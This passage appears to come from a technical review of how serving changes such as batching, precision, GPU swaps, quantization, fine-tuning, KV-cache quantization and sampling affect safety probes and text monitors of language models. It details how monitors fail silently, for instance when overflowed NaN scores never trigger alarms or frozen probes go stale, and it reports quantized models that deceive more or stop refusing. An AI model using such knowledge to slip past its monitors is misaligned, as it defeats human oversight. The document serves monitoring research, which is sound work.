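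The number of false alarms can stay the same while many of the individual alarms change. Khatri's flip rates are for probes that choose the likelier of two classes, whereas a safety monitor's threshold lies far out in the tail of the harmless scores. At the 20th token, the scores from two configurations had a correlation of 0.96. If a monitor's scores on harmless cases were Gaussian with that correlation, about 29% of its false alarms at a 1% false-positive rate would disappear under the other configuration, and as many new ones would appear. The provider with 10,000 false alarms a day would still get 10,000, but about 2,900 of them would concern different conversations. The monitor would be as accurate as before, but the change would matter to a user whose account the provider suspends after an alarm, or to an auditor who tries to reproduce one.

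### Three regimes and the float16 overflow

Khatri's three classes of disturbance each correspond to one part of these results. Noise at the prompt is benign, and operators can ignore it. Noise during decoding is behaviourally consequential because it changes the text, so operators should measure its effect under the configuration they use. The third class, validity failure, calls for a check that detects the fault and stops execution.

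Gemma-3-4B's overflow in float16 is an example of a validity failure. In Khatri's runs, every activation from the middle of the model onwards and every token score was NaN ("not a number"), for all datasets and batch sizes. Developers who encountered the overflow in 2025 traced it to how the model scales its input vectors, combined with large weights after its normalization steps.

A monitor can fail silently when a model's activations overflow. In standard floating-point arithmetic, NaN is never greater than any number, so a probe that raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold will not raise one if the score is NaN. Gemma's activations were still finite after the third block, so a probe that early in the model would return normal-looking scores, but after the first token it would be scoring text that the model had picked from invalid numbers. Gemma failed so completely that an operator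 would notice at once, but a model that overflowed only on rare inputs could keep working for most users while its monitor missed those inputs. Checking for non-finite values takes little compute and would catch the fault in either case, provided that the check covers the later layers and the token scores as well as the layer the probe reads.

For monitors that read generated text, Khatri suggests batch-invariant decoding, or running the finished text through the model again deterministically before probing it. Rerunning the text makes the monitor's verdict on it reproducible, which helps auditors, but it can't undo the larger effect, because the model has already written a different text.

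### Less stable neighbourhoods

Some monitors compare a new case with the most similar cases in a reference set instead of drawing a boundary through the activations. Khatri did not test such a monitor but measured whether a text's nearest neighbours stay the same when the configuration changes. For each text, Khatri listed the ten texts with the closest activations under each of two configurations, then divided the number of texts the lists shared by the number of distinct texts across the two lists. Identical lists score 1, and lists that share nine of their ten texts score 0.82.

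At the prompt, the lists of each text's nearest neighbours overlapped by an average of 95% in bfloat16 and 99% in float16, although the lowest overlap in any comparison was 70%. The overall arrangement of the texts barely changed, scoring at least 0.995 on a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical. Noise of 1% is too small to move a text far relative to the whole set, but it can easily swap two neighbours that are almost equally far away. Shorter lists were slightly less stable, with an overlap of 94.2% for five neighbours and 95.9% for 50.

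Changing the batch size in bfloat16 reduced the overlap to 0.45 by the 20th generated token, which corresponds to about six shared neighbours out of ten. Changed text probably explains most of this drop, since a quarter of the texts had a different token at that position and could also drop out of other texts' neighbour lists. A monitor that averages over many neighbours would be less affected than one that depends on the nearest few. Whether a monitor's alarms would flip also depends on whether the new neighbours have the same labels as the old ones, which Khatri did not measure.

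### Harder tasks, longer answers and larger batches

Sentiment and spam are easier to detect than deception or harmful intent, so Khatri's probes probably had larger margins than a safety monitor would. There is a hint of this in the results, where accuracy at generated tokens moved by an average of 0.36 points on reviews, the harder task, and 0.20 points on spam. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained harm probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same three models. The probes' F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 99% on one set of jailbreak attempts but only 83% and 84% on two broader sets of harmful content. Probes that make that many errors are likely to have many cases near the decision boundary, so the same noise should flip more verdicts than it did with spam.

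The decoding results are harder to apply to deployed monitors, and they could overstate or understate the effect there. Khatri's probes read a single generated token and classified the review or message in the prompt, whose label stays the same whatever the model writes next. A deception monitor classifies the answer itself, so its verdict should change if a different token leads to an honest answer instead of a misleading one. But deployed probes often average over a whole answer, which may reduce the effect of wording differences that matter at a single token.

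Khatri trained each probe only once, so the results don't show how a change of 0.47 points compares with the effect of retraining the probe with a different random seed. The case-by-case comparison also covers only the last layer and probes trained in float32.

Production servers use batches much larger than 16 and change their size constantly. The little evidence on batch size alone is mildly reassuring. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that token probabilities became more reproducible as the batch grew from 8 to 32, and less reproducible as the model was split across more GPUs. Neither finding covers batches of several hundred requests.

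The closest thing to a replication is an August 2026 study in which Khatri and Dun Li Chan rebuilt safety probes on several model families. According to Khatri, batch size again left prompt activations largely unchanged. The study supports the prompt result on safety data, but it shares an author with the original and is not evidence about generated text.

### What a different GPU changes

Khatri's experiments cannot show the effect of changing only the hardware. Most runs used an NVIDIA L4, but the two 8-billion-parameter models were too large for it in float32, so those runs used an A100. For these two models, every comparison between float32 and a 16-bit format therefore also involves a change of GPU. Khatri's conclusions still hold when comparisons are limited to runs on the same GPU, which include all the batch-size comparisons.

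Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared the text that models generated on different GPUs, but did not test probes. They gave three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters the same mathematics and science questions on an A100, an L40S and an H100, with identical software, bfloat16 and greedy decoding. Depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of the questions got different answers on at least two of the GPUs. Reshuffling the batches on a single GPU changed at most 25% of the answers.

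The two figures count slightly different things, because the first includes a difference between any of three pairs of GPUs. If three texts are not all the same, at least two of the three pairs must differ, so the average rate per pair of GPUs is at least two thirds of the published figure. Even that minimum is higher than the rate for reshuffled batches in every combination of model and test. Different GPUs use different kernels, and their matrix units also round differently internally, so changing the GPU adds a source of noise that changing the batch does not.

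Cooper and colleagues also found that the model's two highest scores lay within 0.1 of each other at about 1% of tokens, and that changing the GPU typically moved the gap between them by 0.06. The share of tokens with a gap below a given size is roughly proportional to that size, so ten times less noise changes about ten times fewer tokens, and only reproducing the scores exactly would prevent every change. From these figures, each token has an estimated 0.3% chance of changing, since noise overturns a near-tie only when it moves the gap in the right direction. The chance that at least one token changes is then about 6% over 20 tokens, 60% over 300 and 95% over 1,000. Khatri stopped after 20 tokens, but among the longer answers that real users get, a majority could easily diverge.

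Float32 arithmetic reduced the differences between GPUs to about half a percent of the questions or less, although the underlying numbers still rarely matched exactly. In those runs, the last digits of results on the A100 changed whenever a request was batched with others, whereas Khatri saw identical prompt activations on an A100 at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. The two experiments used different kernels and input shapes, so float32 alone does not guarantee that results are independent of the batch.

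An unintended change in the prompt can easily spoil a comparison between GPUs. The prompt template for Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models Cooper and colleagues tested, inserts the current date. When a test ran past midnight, they saw differences of up to 37.6% between GPUs on questions that otherwise got identical answers, until they held the date constant.

The noise a GPU produces in daily use seems to vary little with its make, though this noise is separate from the effect of moving to a new GPU. Fu and colleagues tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910, with batches of 2 to 16 requests, and found that token probabilities varied by similar amounts on all of them. They used only ten test questions.

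### Mixture-of-experts models

All the models so far are dense, meaning that every token passes through the entire network. Many larger models use a mixture of experts instead. In each layer, a router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. When two experts are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can send the token to a different one. In a dense model, an equally small difference usually stays small until the model picks its next token.

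*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a mixture-of-experts model chooses different experts when it runs on a different engine. The researchers had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems on the inference engine SGLang, then passed the same text through Megatron, a training engine. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of the tokens were sent to a different expert in at least one layer. The two engines' token probabilities diverged 2.4 times as much as those of the dense model Qwen3-8B. When the researchers forced Megatron to use the experts that SGLang had chosen, the divergence fell by half, nearly to the level of the dense model, which indicates that routing caused most of the extra noise.

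Changes that do not affect a dense model can therefore matter here. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) generated text under various configurations with a fixed random seed. They then ran the same text through a reference configuration, vLLM on an H200 GPU, to compute which token it would have generated at each point.

| Configuration that wrote the text | Llama-3.1-8B (dense) | Qwen3-8B (dense) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (experts) |
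|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| A100 instead of H200 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Four H200s instead of one | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hugging Face engine instead of vLLM | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| KV cache in 8 bits | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Weights in 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |

The percentages are the share of tokens on which the two configurations agreed. Changing the GPU or engine made no visible difference for the dense models. For the mixture-of-experts model, changing the engine reduced agreement more than storing the KV cache in 8 bits did. Karvonen and colleagues considered this drop too large to be ordinary noise and left the Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline. Part of the drop may come from real differences between the two implementations.

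Extra precision may help mixture-of-experts models less than dense ones. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) describes training runs that differed only in how the work was split across GPUs. The mixture-of-experts models drifted apart at any precision, while the stability of a dense model depended on the amount of numerical noise. These results are only suggestive for serving, because training feeds each small difference back into the weights and serving does not.

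None of these experiments attached a probe, but they undermine the reason Khatri's probes were so stable at the prompt, which is that activations on a fixed text moved by only about 1%. If a different expert handles the last token of a prompt, the residual stream there may move much further, and a probe could flip without any change in the text. The final outputs still agreed on at least 95% of tokens, so the disturbance may often fade by the end of the model, but probes usually read from the middle layers. Repeating the prompt half of Khatri's experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B would show whether this happens in one such model.

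## Experiments that quantize or fine-tune the monitored model

Quantization permanently changes a model's weights, so the errors it introduces don't vary from run to run as rounding noise does. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it is meant to change what the model does, so it counts as a change to the model rather than the serving stack. Researchers test the two side by side because operators make both changes without retraining their monitors. The damage from fine-tuning also serves as a baseline for judging the damage from quantization.

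### Number formats and adapters

INT8 stores each weight as one of 256 evenly spaced values. The common bitsandbytes version keeps unusually large activations in 16 bits. NF4 uses 4 bits, which allow only 16 values, and these lie closer together near zero because most weights are small. GPTQ and AWQ also typically use 4 bits, but their rounding depends on sample text run through the model. GPTQ rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. AWQ rescales the weights that multiply large activations before rounding, so that they lose less precision. W8A8 stores both weights and activations in 8 bits.

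LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The operator can compute the adapter's contribution separately while serving or merge it into $W$ beforehand. QLoRA trains the same kind of adapter on top of a model whose weights are stored in NF4.

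### Frozen probes on updated models

In a benchmark from June 2026, Duan trained four kinds of linear probe on two models in bfloat16, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and then froze the probes. Three kinds were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information. The fourth, the refusal probe, was trained to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. Each probe read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and ran the same test prompts through them again. The updates were five quantization formats, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and privacy), three merged versions of those adapters, and a QLoRA safety adapter.

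With six layers and five training samples per probe, this gave 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Gemma had no public checkpoints in GPTQ, AWQ or W8A8, so 2,520 cells remained. Duan counted an AUROC loss of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
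| GPTQ, AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantization caused a big drop in only 16 of 840 cells, or 1.9%. With any cutoff for a big drop between 0.03 and 0.07, fewer than 7% of the quantization cells had one, compared with more than 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Quantization left the probes nearly unchanged at every layer Duan tested, while fine-tuning damaged them at most layers.

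The 840 quantization cells are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only seven quantized models and the five probes in each group were trained on overlapping samples of the same data. Duan's 95% confidence interval for the rate of big drops, 1.2% to 3.1%, treats the cells as independent, so it is probably too narrow. The gap between 2% and 43% is still far too large for the dependence between cells to explain.

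Merging an adapter is itself a serving change, because it alters the arithmetic but would give the same result in exact mathematics. Merging had almost no effect on the probes. Of the 720 pairs of merged and separate adapters, only three had a big drop in one version and not in the other. The damage therefore came from the new weights, not from how the engine applied them.

The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is harder to interpret because the QLoRA row covers only a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows are averages over three adapters with different training data. Some of the gap between 43% and 54% may therefore come from the training data rather than the 4-bit base.

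### Which monitors went stale

The monitors differed widely in how well they survived the same updates:

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in share caught at 1% FPR | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
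| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

These figures combine all 12 updates, and quantization makes up a third of each monitor's cells. Quantization caused only 16 big drops in total, so the rates for fine-tuning alone must be higher, between 82% and 86% for personal information and between 8% and 12% for refusal.

Duan suggests that the privacy probe was fragile because it detects a narrow, surface-level property of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad one such as harm. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model to handle personal information differently, but this can't fully explain the fragility, because safety training left the refusal probe comparatively stable.

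AUROC understates the damage at strict thresholds. The high-stakes probe typically lost only 0.014 in AUROC, but its detection rate at a 1% FPR fell by 11.7 percentage points. The figures at a 1% FPR are rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative prompts. That allows only one false alarm, so a single unusual prompt can change the result. Duan doesn't report the detection rate at a 1% FPR for quantization alone.

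A probe can perform worse after a model update because the model no longer represents the property, or because the model represents it in a different direction from the one the probe reads. Duan's results favour the second explanation. In a check of 42 cells, new probes trained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, which requires no labels, also recovered most of the lost performance.

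The benchmark's main limitation is that its probes read prompts, which are identical before and after an update. In a smaller check of 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the response and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

### A follow-up on a smaller model

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, repeated part of the benchmark with the refusal probe. They used Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which Duan had not tested, and fine-tuned both on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table shows the average change in the AUROC of ordinary linear probes:

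| Update | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | −0.003 | −0.023 |
| NF4 | −0.002 | −0.036 |
| LoRA | −0.051 to −0.081 | −0.080 to −0.097 |
| QLoRA | −0.048 to −0.058 | −0.093 to −0.098 |

The follow-up confirms that quantization does much less damage than fine-tuning, but the smaller model was clearly less robust. Most of its loss under quantization came from one of the six layers, so the average across layers understates the loss for a monitor attached to that one. If that layer accounted for all of the loss, a probe there would have lost about 0.2 in AUROC under NF4.

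The refusal probe was Duan's most stable monitor, but in Bakker and Louizos's tests, fine-tuning lowered its score by 0.05 to 0.10. Different training data may explain some of the difference. Bakker and Louizos also report averages, which a few bad layers can pull down, while Duan reports medians. It therefore seems premature to call any particular type of monitor safe from fine-tuning. In Bakker and Louizos's tests, the score fell much less for a different probe design, which compares each activation with a set of reference examples.

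### Damage to internal features

Other measurements suggest that quantization changes a model's internal activations considerably. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measured these changes with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks an activation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Researchers can often interpret a single feature, for instance as a reference to a place or a tone of voice. Duan kept the SAE fixed, ran the same text through the original and the quantized model, and correlated each feature's values between the two. A feature "survived" if the correlation exceeded 0.9.

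On Gemma-2-2B, 99% of the active features survived at 8 bits, 81% at 7, 51% at 6, 28% at 5 and 12% at 4. At 6 bits, every feature that failed the test still had a correlation of at least 0.5, so quantization had degraded these features without destroying them. At 4 bits, 55% fell below 0.5.

This result seems to conflict with the benchmark, where quantizing the instruction-tuned version of the same model to 4 bits had little effect on the probes. The rounding method explains part of the difference. For the feature study, Duan rounded every weight to the nearest value, with one scale for each row of a weight matrix. NF4 sets a separate scale for each small block of weights, and GPTQ and AWQ take further steps to limit the error. The feature study's test was also much stricter, because a feature must keep its values across hundreds of thousands of tokens to survive, while a probe only has to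 separate two groups of prompts.

Strong features also survived far better than weak ones. At 6 bits, 92% of the quarter of features with the highest peak values survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. A probe for a broad property such as harm can probably rely on strong features and still work after losing many weak ones. A monitor built on a single weak feature would be at much greater risk.

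The evidence for the title's claim about perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is weaker. Perplexity improved at 7 bits although 19% of the features failed the test. But the unquantized model's perplexity was 459, or 46 with a method that gives the model more context. Both are much higher than a working model of this size should get on ordinary text, which suggests a problem in the set-up. An improvement from such a poor starting point is weak evidence about normal use.

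In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for damage in safety-related neurons, defined as the 5% in each layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In 11 models quantized with AWQ or GPTQ, these neurons had 1.39 times as much absolute error as the others. This may not mean that safety is especially fragile, because neurons with large differences between prompts tend to have large activations, which usually also have large absolute errors. The ratio also didn't predict which models became less safe.

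Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026), on the ChimeraForge website, describes the same experiments at greater length, so it is not independent confirmation. Some of its figures differ slightly.

### Stable AUROC with a different alarm rate

None of these studies measured the number of alarms at the old threshold, which is what an operator would notice first. AUROC cannot show this number, because shifting all scores equally leaves their ranking unchanged. The share of cases caught at a 1% FPR cannot show it either, because it is calculated after resetting the threshold to restore the 1%. In the earlier example with Gaussian scores, a shift of half a standard deviation raised the FPR from 1% to 3.4% and left AUROC at 0.98.

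The measurements of internal damage would not detect such a shift either. Adding a constant to a feature does not change its correlations. Kadadekar compared the "refusal direction", which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, before and after quantization. In every quantized model, its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. But a constant added to both averages cancels in the subtraction, so it would not change the refusal direction.

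The alarm rate can therefore change a lot while AUROC stays stable, although nobody has shown that common quantization methods cause this in practice. Researchers could check with little extra work, because experiments like Duan's already produce scores on harmless prompts before and after quantization.

### When the quantized model behaves differently

Extra alarms after quantization might also be correct, because the model may have become less safe. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts that invite it to deceive and used another language model to judge the answers.

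| Format | Complied with deceptive requests | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 42.7% | 14.7% |
| INT8 | 47.0% | 13.3% |
| AWQ | 45.3% | 11.0% |
| INT4 | 53.7% | 19.0% |

The 11-point rise for deception under INT4 is about 2.7 times its standard error, if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. The other differences are small enough to be due to chance. This INT4 is a plain 4-bit format; AWQ, also 4-bit, did much better on both tests. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, INT4 raised the share of incoherent answers to harmful requests from 3% to 42%, so some of the apparent change in safety at that size is due to incoherence.

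Kadadekar found much larger changes in refusals. The study covers six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in up to nine formats. In seven of the 11 versions quantized with AWQ or GPTQ, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, and the worst case was Llama-3.2-1B in GPTQ. The usual measures of text quality barely fell or even improved in these seven, so an operator who tested only quality would have approved them all.

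The number of bits poorly predicted how much the refusal rate would change. As measured by a language model judge, AWQ changed the rate by up to 57 percentage points and GPTQ by up to 51. The largest change with Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular for running models on personal computers, was 2.7 points. Formats with 5 to 8 bits had similarly small changes, while a 2-bit format changed the rate by up to 16 points.

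The two accounts of this study differ on Qwen2.5-7B, the model on which Duan found that probes stayed accurate after GPTQ and AWQ quantization. Banterhearts class both quantized versions as dangerous, but Kadadekar's paper does not. It is therefore unclear whether quantization had changed the model's behaviour when Duan's probes stayed accurate.

The refusal direction survived even in the models that stopped refusing, so a model can apparently still recognize a harmful request and comply anyway. A probe that flags harmful prompts would then raise the same alarms as before, even though the model had become less safe. Only a monitor that also checks the answers could detect the change.

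Earlier research doesn't settle how common such losses are. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews this research and calls the results for quantization after training inconclusive. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can either strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to refuse. One of the more worrying results comes from a study cited in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that earlier training had removed.

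A real change in the model's behaviour may not noticeably change the number of alarms. For the provider with a million conversations a day and about 10,000 false alarms, suppose that one conversation in 1,000 invites the model to deceive. If quantization raises the share of deceptive answers in those conversations from 43% to 54%, the model gives 110 more deceptive answers a day. A monitor that catches 90% of them would raise 99 more alarms, which is about as much as the number of false alarms varies by chance from day to day. If quantization instead shifted the monitor's scores enough to raise the FPR from 1% to 3.4%, there would be about 24,000 more false alarms a day. On these assumptions, a sudden jump in alarms after quantization is much more likely to come from the monitor's scores than from the model's behaviour. A real loss of honesty would probably go unnoticed unless someone tested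 for it directly.

### Quantized KV caches

An operator can also quantize only the KV cache, which takes up most of the memory in long conversations. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) measured how many of a model's original refusals turned into compliance when the cache was quantized. They tested 11 models and found no number of bits that was safe for all of them. Qwen-2.5-7B began to fail at 6 bits. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 92% at 2 bits. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

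The problem also appeared in vLLM with 8-bit floating-point caches, which production systems use. Qwen lost 30% of its refusals when the format had 2 mantissa bits and 7% when it had 3. It lost only 0.2% with the evenly spaced 8-bit values that Xu and colleagues simulated.

They trace many of these failures to a few dimensions of the cache with very large values. Suppose the largest dimension spans 150 units and the engine uses one 4-bit scale for the whole layer. The scale has 15 steps of 10 units each, so the values of a dimension that varies by only 5 units may all round to the same number. If the model relies on that dimension to refuse, rounding erases the information it needs. Using a separate scale for each dimension helps in such cases, but much less in models where the large dimensions themselves carry the information.

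At the most sensitive layer, quantization error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times as strong in one model as in another, and the effect on a probe could vary just as much between models. Duan's results for quantized weights therefore can't be assumed to apply to quantized caches.

### Deception probes and other gaps

Nobody seems to have published a test of a frozen probe with a quantized KV cache, or on a model quantized to fewer than 4 bits. Nobody appears to have trained a deception probe on a full-precision model and then run it unchanged on a quantized version, either.

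The nearest result comes from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), which studies models trained under the supervision of a lie detector. The detector's AUROC and FPR were about the same for 4-bit and 16-bit models, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each training set-up apparently had its own detector, though, so the result shows that a detector can work on a 4-bit model but doesn't show whether one built for a 16-bit model would still work after that model is quantized.

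Two other studies trained their probes directly on quantized models, and neither has a full-precision baseline. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes for false answers reached an AUROC of 0.998 on 4-bit models. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B in 8 bits. Their best probe on a set of role-played lies had an AUROC of 0.71 and caught 8% of the lies at a 1% FPR. The same probe had scored 1.0 on new examples of the kind it was trained on, also in 8 bits, so most of the weakness probably comes from the change of task. How much comes from the 8-bit format is unknown, because the probe wasn't tested on the unquantized model.

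## Experiments in which the text changes: batching, sampling, tokenizers and prompt templates

Khatri's experiments showed that changes to the text disturb monitors far more than changes to the arithmetic do. Batching, speculative decoding and sampling settings can all change the model's answer. A new tokenizer or prompt template changes the input, so the model receives different tokens even when the user types the same message.

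### Batching and refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching changes which requests a model refuses. Three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts at batch sizes from 1 to 32 with greedy decoding, and a program labelled every answer. Some prompts tested safety, for instance with harmful requests that the model should refuse. Others tested capability, mostly with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science. When the batch size changed, 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the capability labels also changed.

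The capability questions served as a control. Batching changes the wording of all kinds of answers, so even if safety were no more fragile than anything else, some safety labels would flip, and capability labels would flip about as often. The capability labels flipped less than a third as often, which seemed to rule out general instability as the explanation.

This control can't rule out scoring errors. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, but a model can refuse in many ways, and a program may recognise one phrasing and miss another. A reviewer therefore read 63 candidate cases and found a real change of behaviour in only 17. The other 46 were scoring errors, which occurred, for example, when a refusal was worded differently. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated rate of real flips to about 0.16%, close to the 0.14% for capability labels, so most of the apparent safety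 gap may have come from the scoring.

The 46 errors are relevant to text monitoring because the scoring program was in effect a simple text classifier. In nearly three quarters of the reviewed cases, its verdict changed although the model's behaviour had not. A monitor that relies on particular phrases could fail in the same way after an engine upgrade.

Kadadekar then extended the test to 15 models and found no general safety skew. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels, and more of the safety flips went towards refusal (159) than towards compliance (81). Safety flip rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 2.39%, but nobody reviewed the flips by hand, so the higher rates probably include scoring errors. The share of answers whose text changed at all predicted which models were fragile, with a correlation of 0.91, while the type of safety training did not. Some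 of that correlation is inevitable, since a label can't flip unless the text changes, but operators can still use the share of changed answers as an easy first check that needs no safety labels.

To find the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had flipped before, this time on an H100 GPU. With ordinary kernels, 22 labels flipped again, while batch-invariant kernels produced no flips and left every answer exactly the same. These flips therefore came from batch-dependent arithmetic rather than, for example, a fault in how the engine handled requests. The test can't show how common such flips are, because it included only cases that had already flipped. Even with ordinary kernels, 33 of the 55 didn't flip again, so the details of the stack seem to determine which prompts are affected.

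It is still unclear whether it matters which other users' requests are in the batch. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the experiment could only have detected a change of 4.7 percentage points or more, about 30 times the corrected flip rate. Of the 31 flips that occurred, 28 were towards unsafe answers. Kadadekar could also confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases.

All these tests used fairly small models and greedy decoding, and the 0.16% depends on one reviewer's judgement of 63 cases. The prompts were also far more provocative than normal traffic, so an operator can't multiply 0.16% by the number of daily conversations to predict how many will change.

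### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. With greedy decoding, the large model keeps the guesses that match its own top choices, up to the first mismatch, and substitutes its own token there. The result should be the same text that the large model would have written alone, but checking several tokens at once changes the shape of the computation and therefore the rounding, which can change the text.

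Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, compared 2,859 pairs of answers generated with and without speculative decoding. About 91% of the pairs were identical to the last character. Of the 267 that differed, 10 received different safety labels, or 0.35% of all pairs. Kadadekar also trained one draft model to favor harmful answers. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful prompts instead of 93%. When it was used as the draft model, all 4,006 answers were identical to those produced with the ordinary draft model.

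Switching these set-ups from float16 to bfloat16 changed much more of the text. The paper's abstract gives 36% to 53% as the share that changed, but its results section gives the same range as the share that stayed identical. Either way, no safety rate moved by more than 2.7 points.

Kadadekar didn't test temperatures above zero, where the draft model could affect the text more. At those temperatures, some engines accept any guess to which the large model assigns a high enough probability. At any temperature, the large model also computes activations for the guesses it rejects, and an activation monitor that fails to discard these will score words that the user never saw.

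### Temperature and other sampling settings

If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, an engine running at temperature $T$ picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and the better one's logit is 2 higher. The engine picks the less likely one 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, 2% of the time at 0.5, and never at 0, which is greedy decoding. Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k allows only the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p allows only the most likely tokens that together make up a share $p$ of the probability.

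Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much temperature affects refusals. Four models answered 876 harmful prompts five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or fully complied. The table shows the share of prompts on which the five labels were not all the same:

| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
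|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

At temperature 0 the seed has no effect, so the differences in that row come from rounding and the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 flips. The rates are not directly comparable with Kadadekar's, because Larsen used three labels and counted any disagreement among five runs. But raising the temperature from 0 to 1 multiplied the number of flips by 1.5 to 4.6, so an operator who changes the default temperature should expect many individual verdicts to change.

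Changing the temperature may have little effect on the total amount of bad behaviour. Larsen found that full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because the answers were less coherent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that the deception scores of OpenAI models stayed largely the same at temperatures from 0 to 1. If alarms rise sharply after a temperature change, the monitor is therefore a more likely cause than a drop in the model's honesty.

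*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) provides some evidence on how well monitors rank cases at a new temperature. The researchers trained a classifier at a temperature near 0 to predict from attention patterns whether an answer is correct, then tested it at a temperature of 1, on two models and three sets of questions. AUROC stayed within 0.05 of its original value in four of the six combinations. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, it fell from 0.74 to 0.54 for one model and from 0.94 to 0.70 for the other. The models' own accuracy on that set also fell sharply, to 18% and 12%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

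Monitors that measure the model's uncertainty about each token seem more directly exposed to changes in temperature, since temperature affects which tokens the engine picks. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) tested such measures on 500 mathematics problems at temperatures from 0.3 to 1. AUROC rose steadily with temperature for measures that average over the answer, but stayed between 0.78 and 0.84 for the strongest measures.

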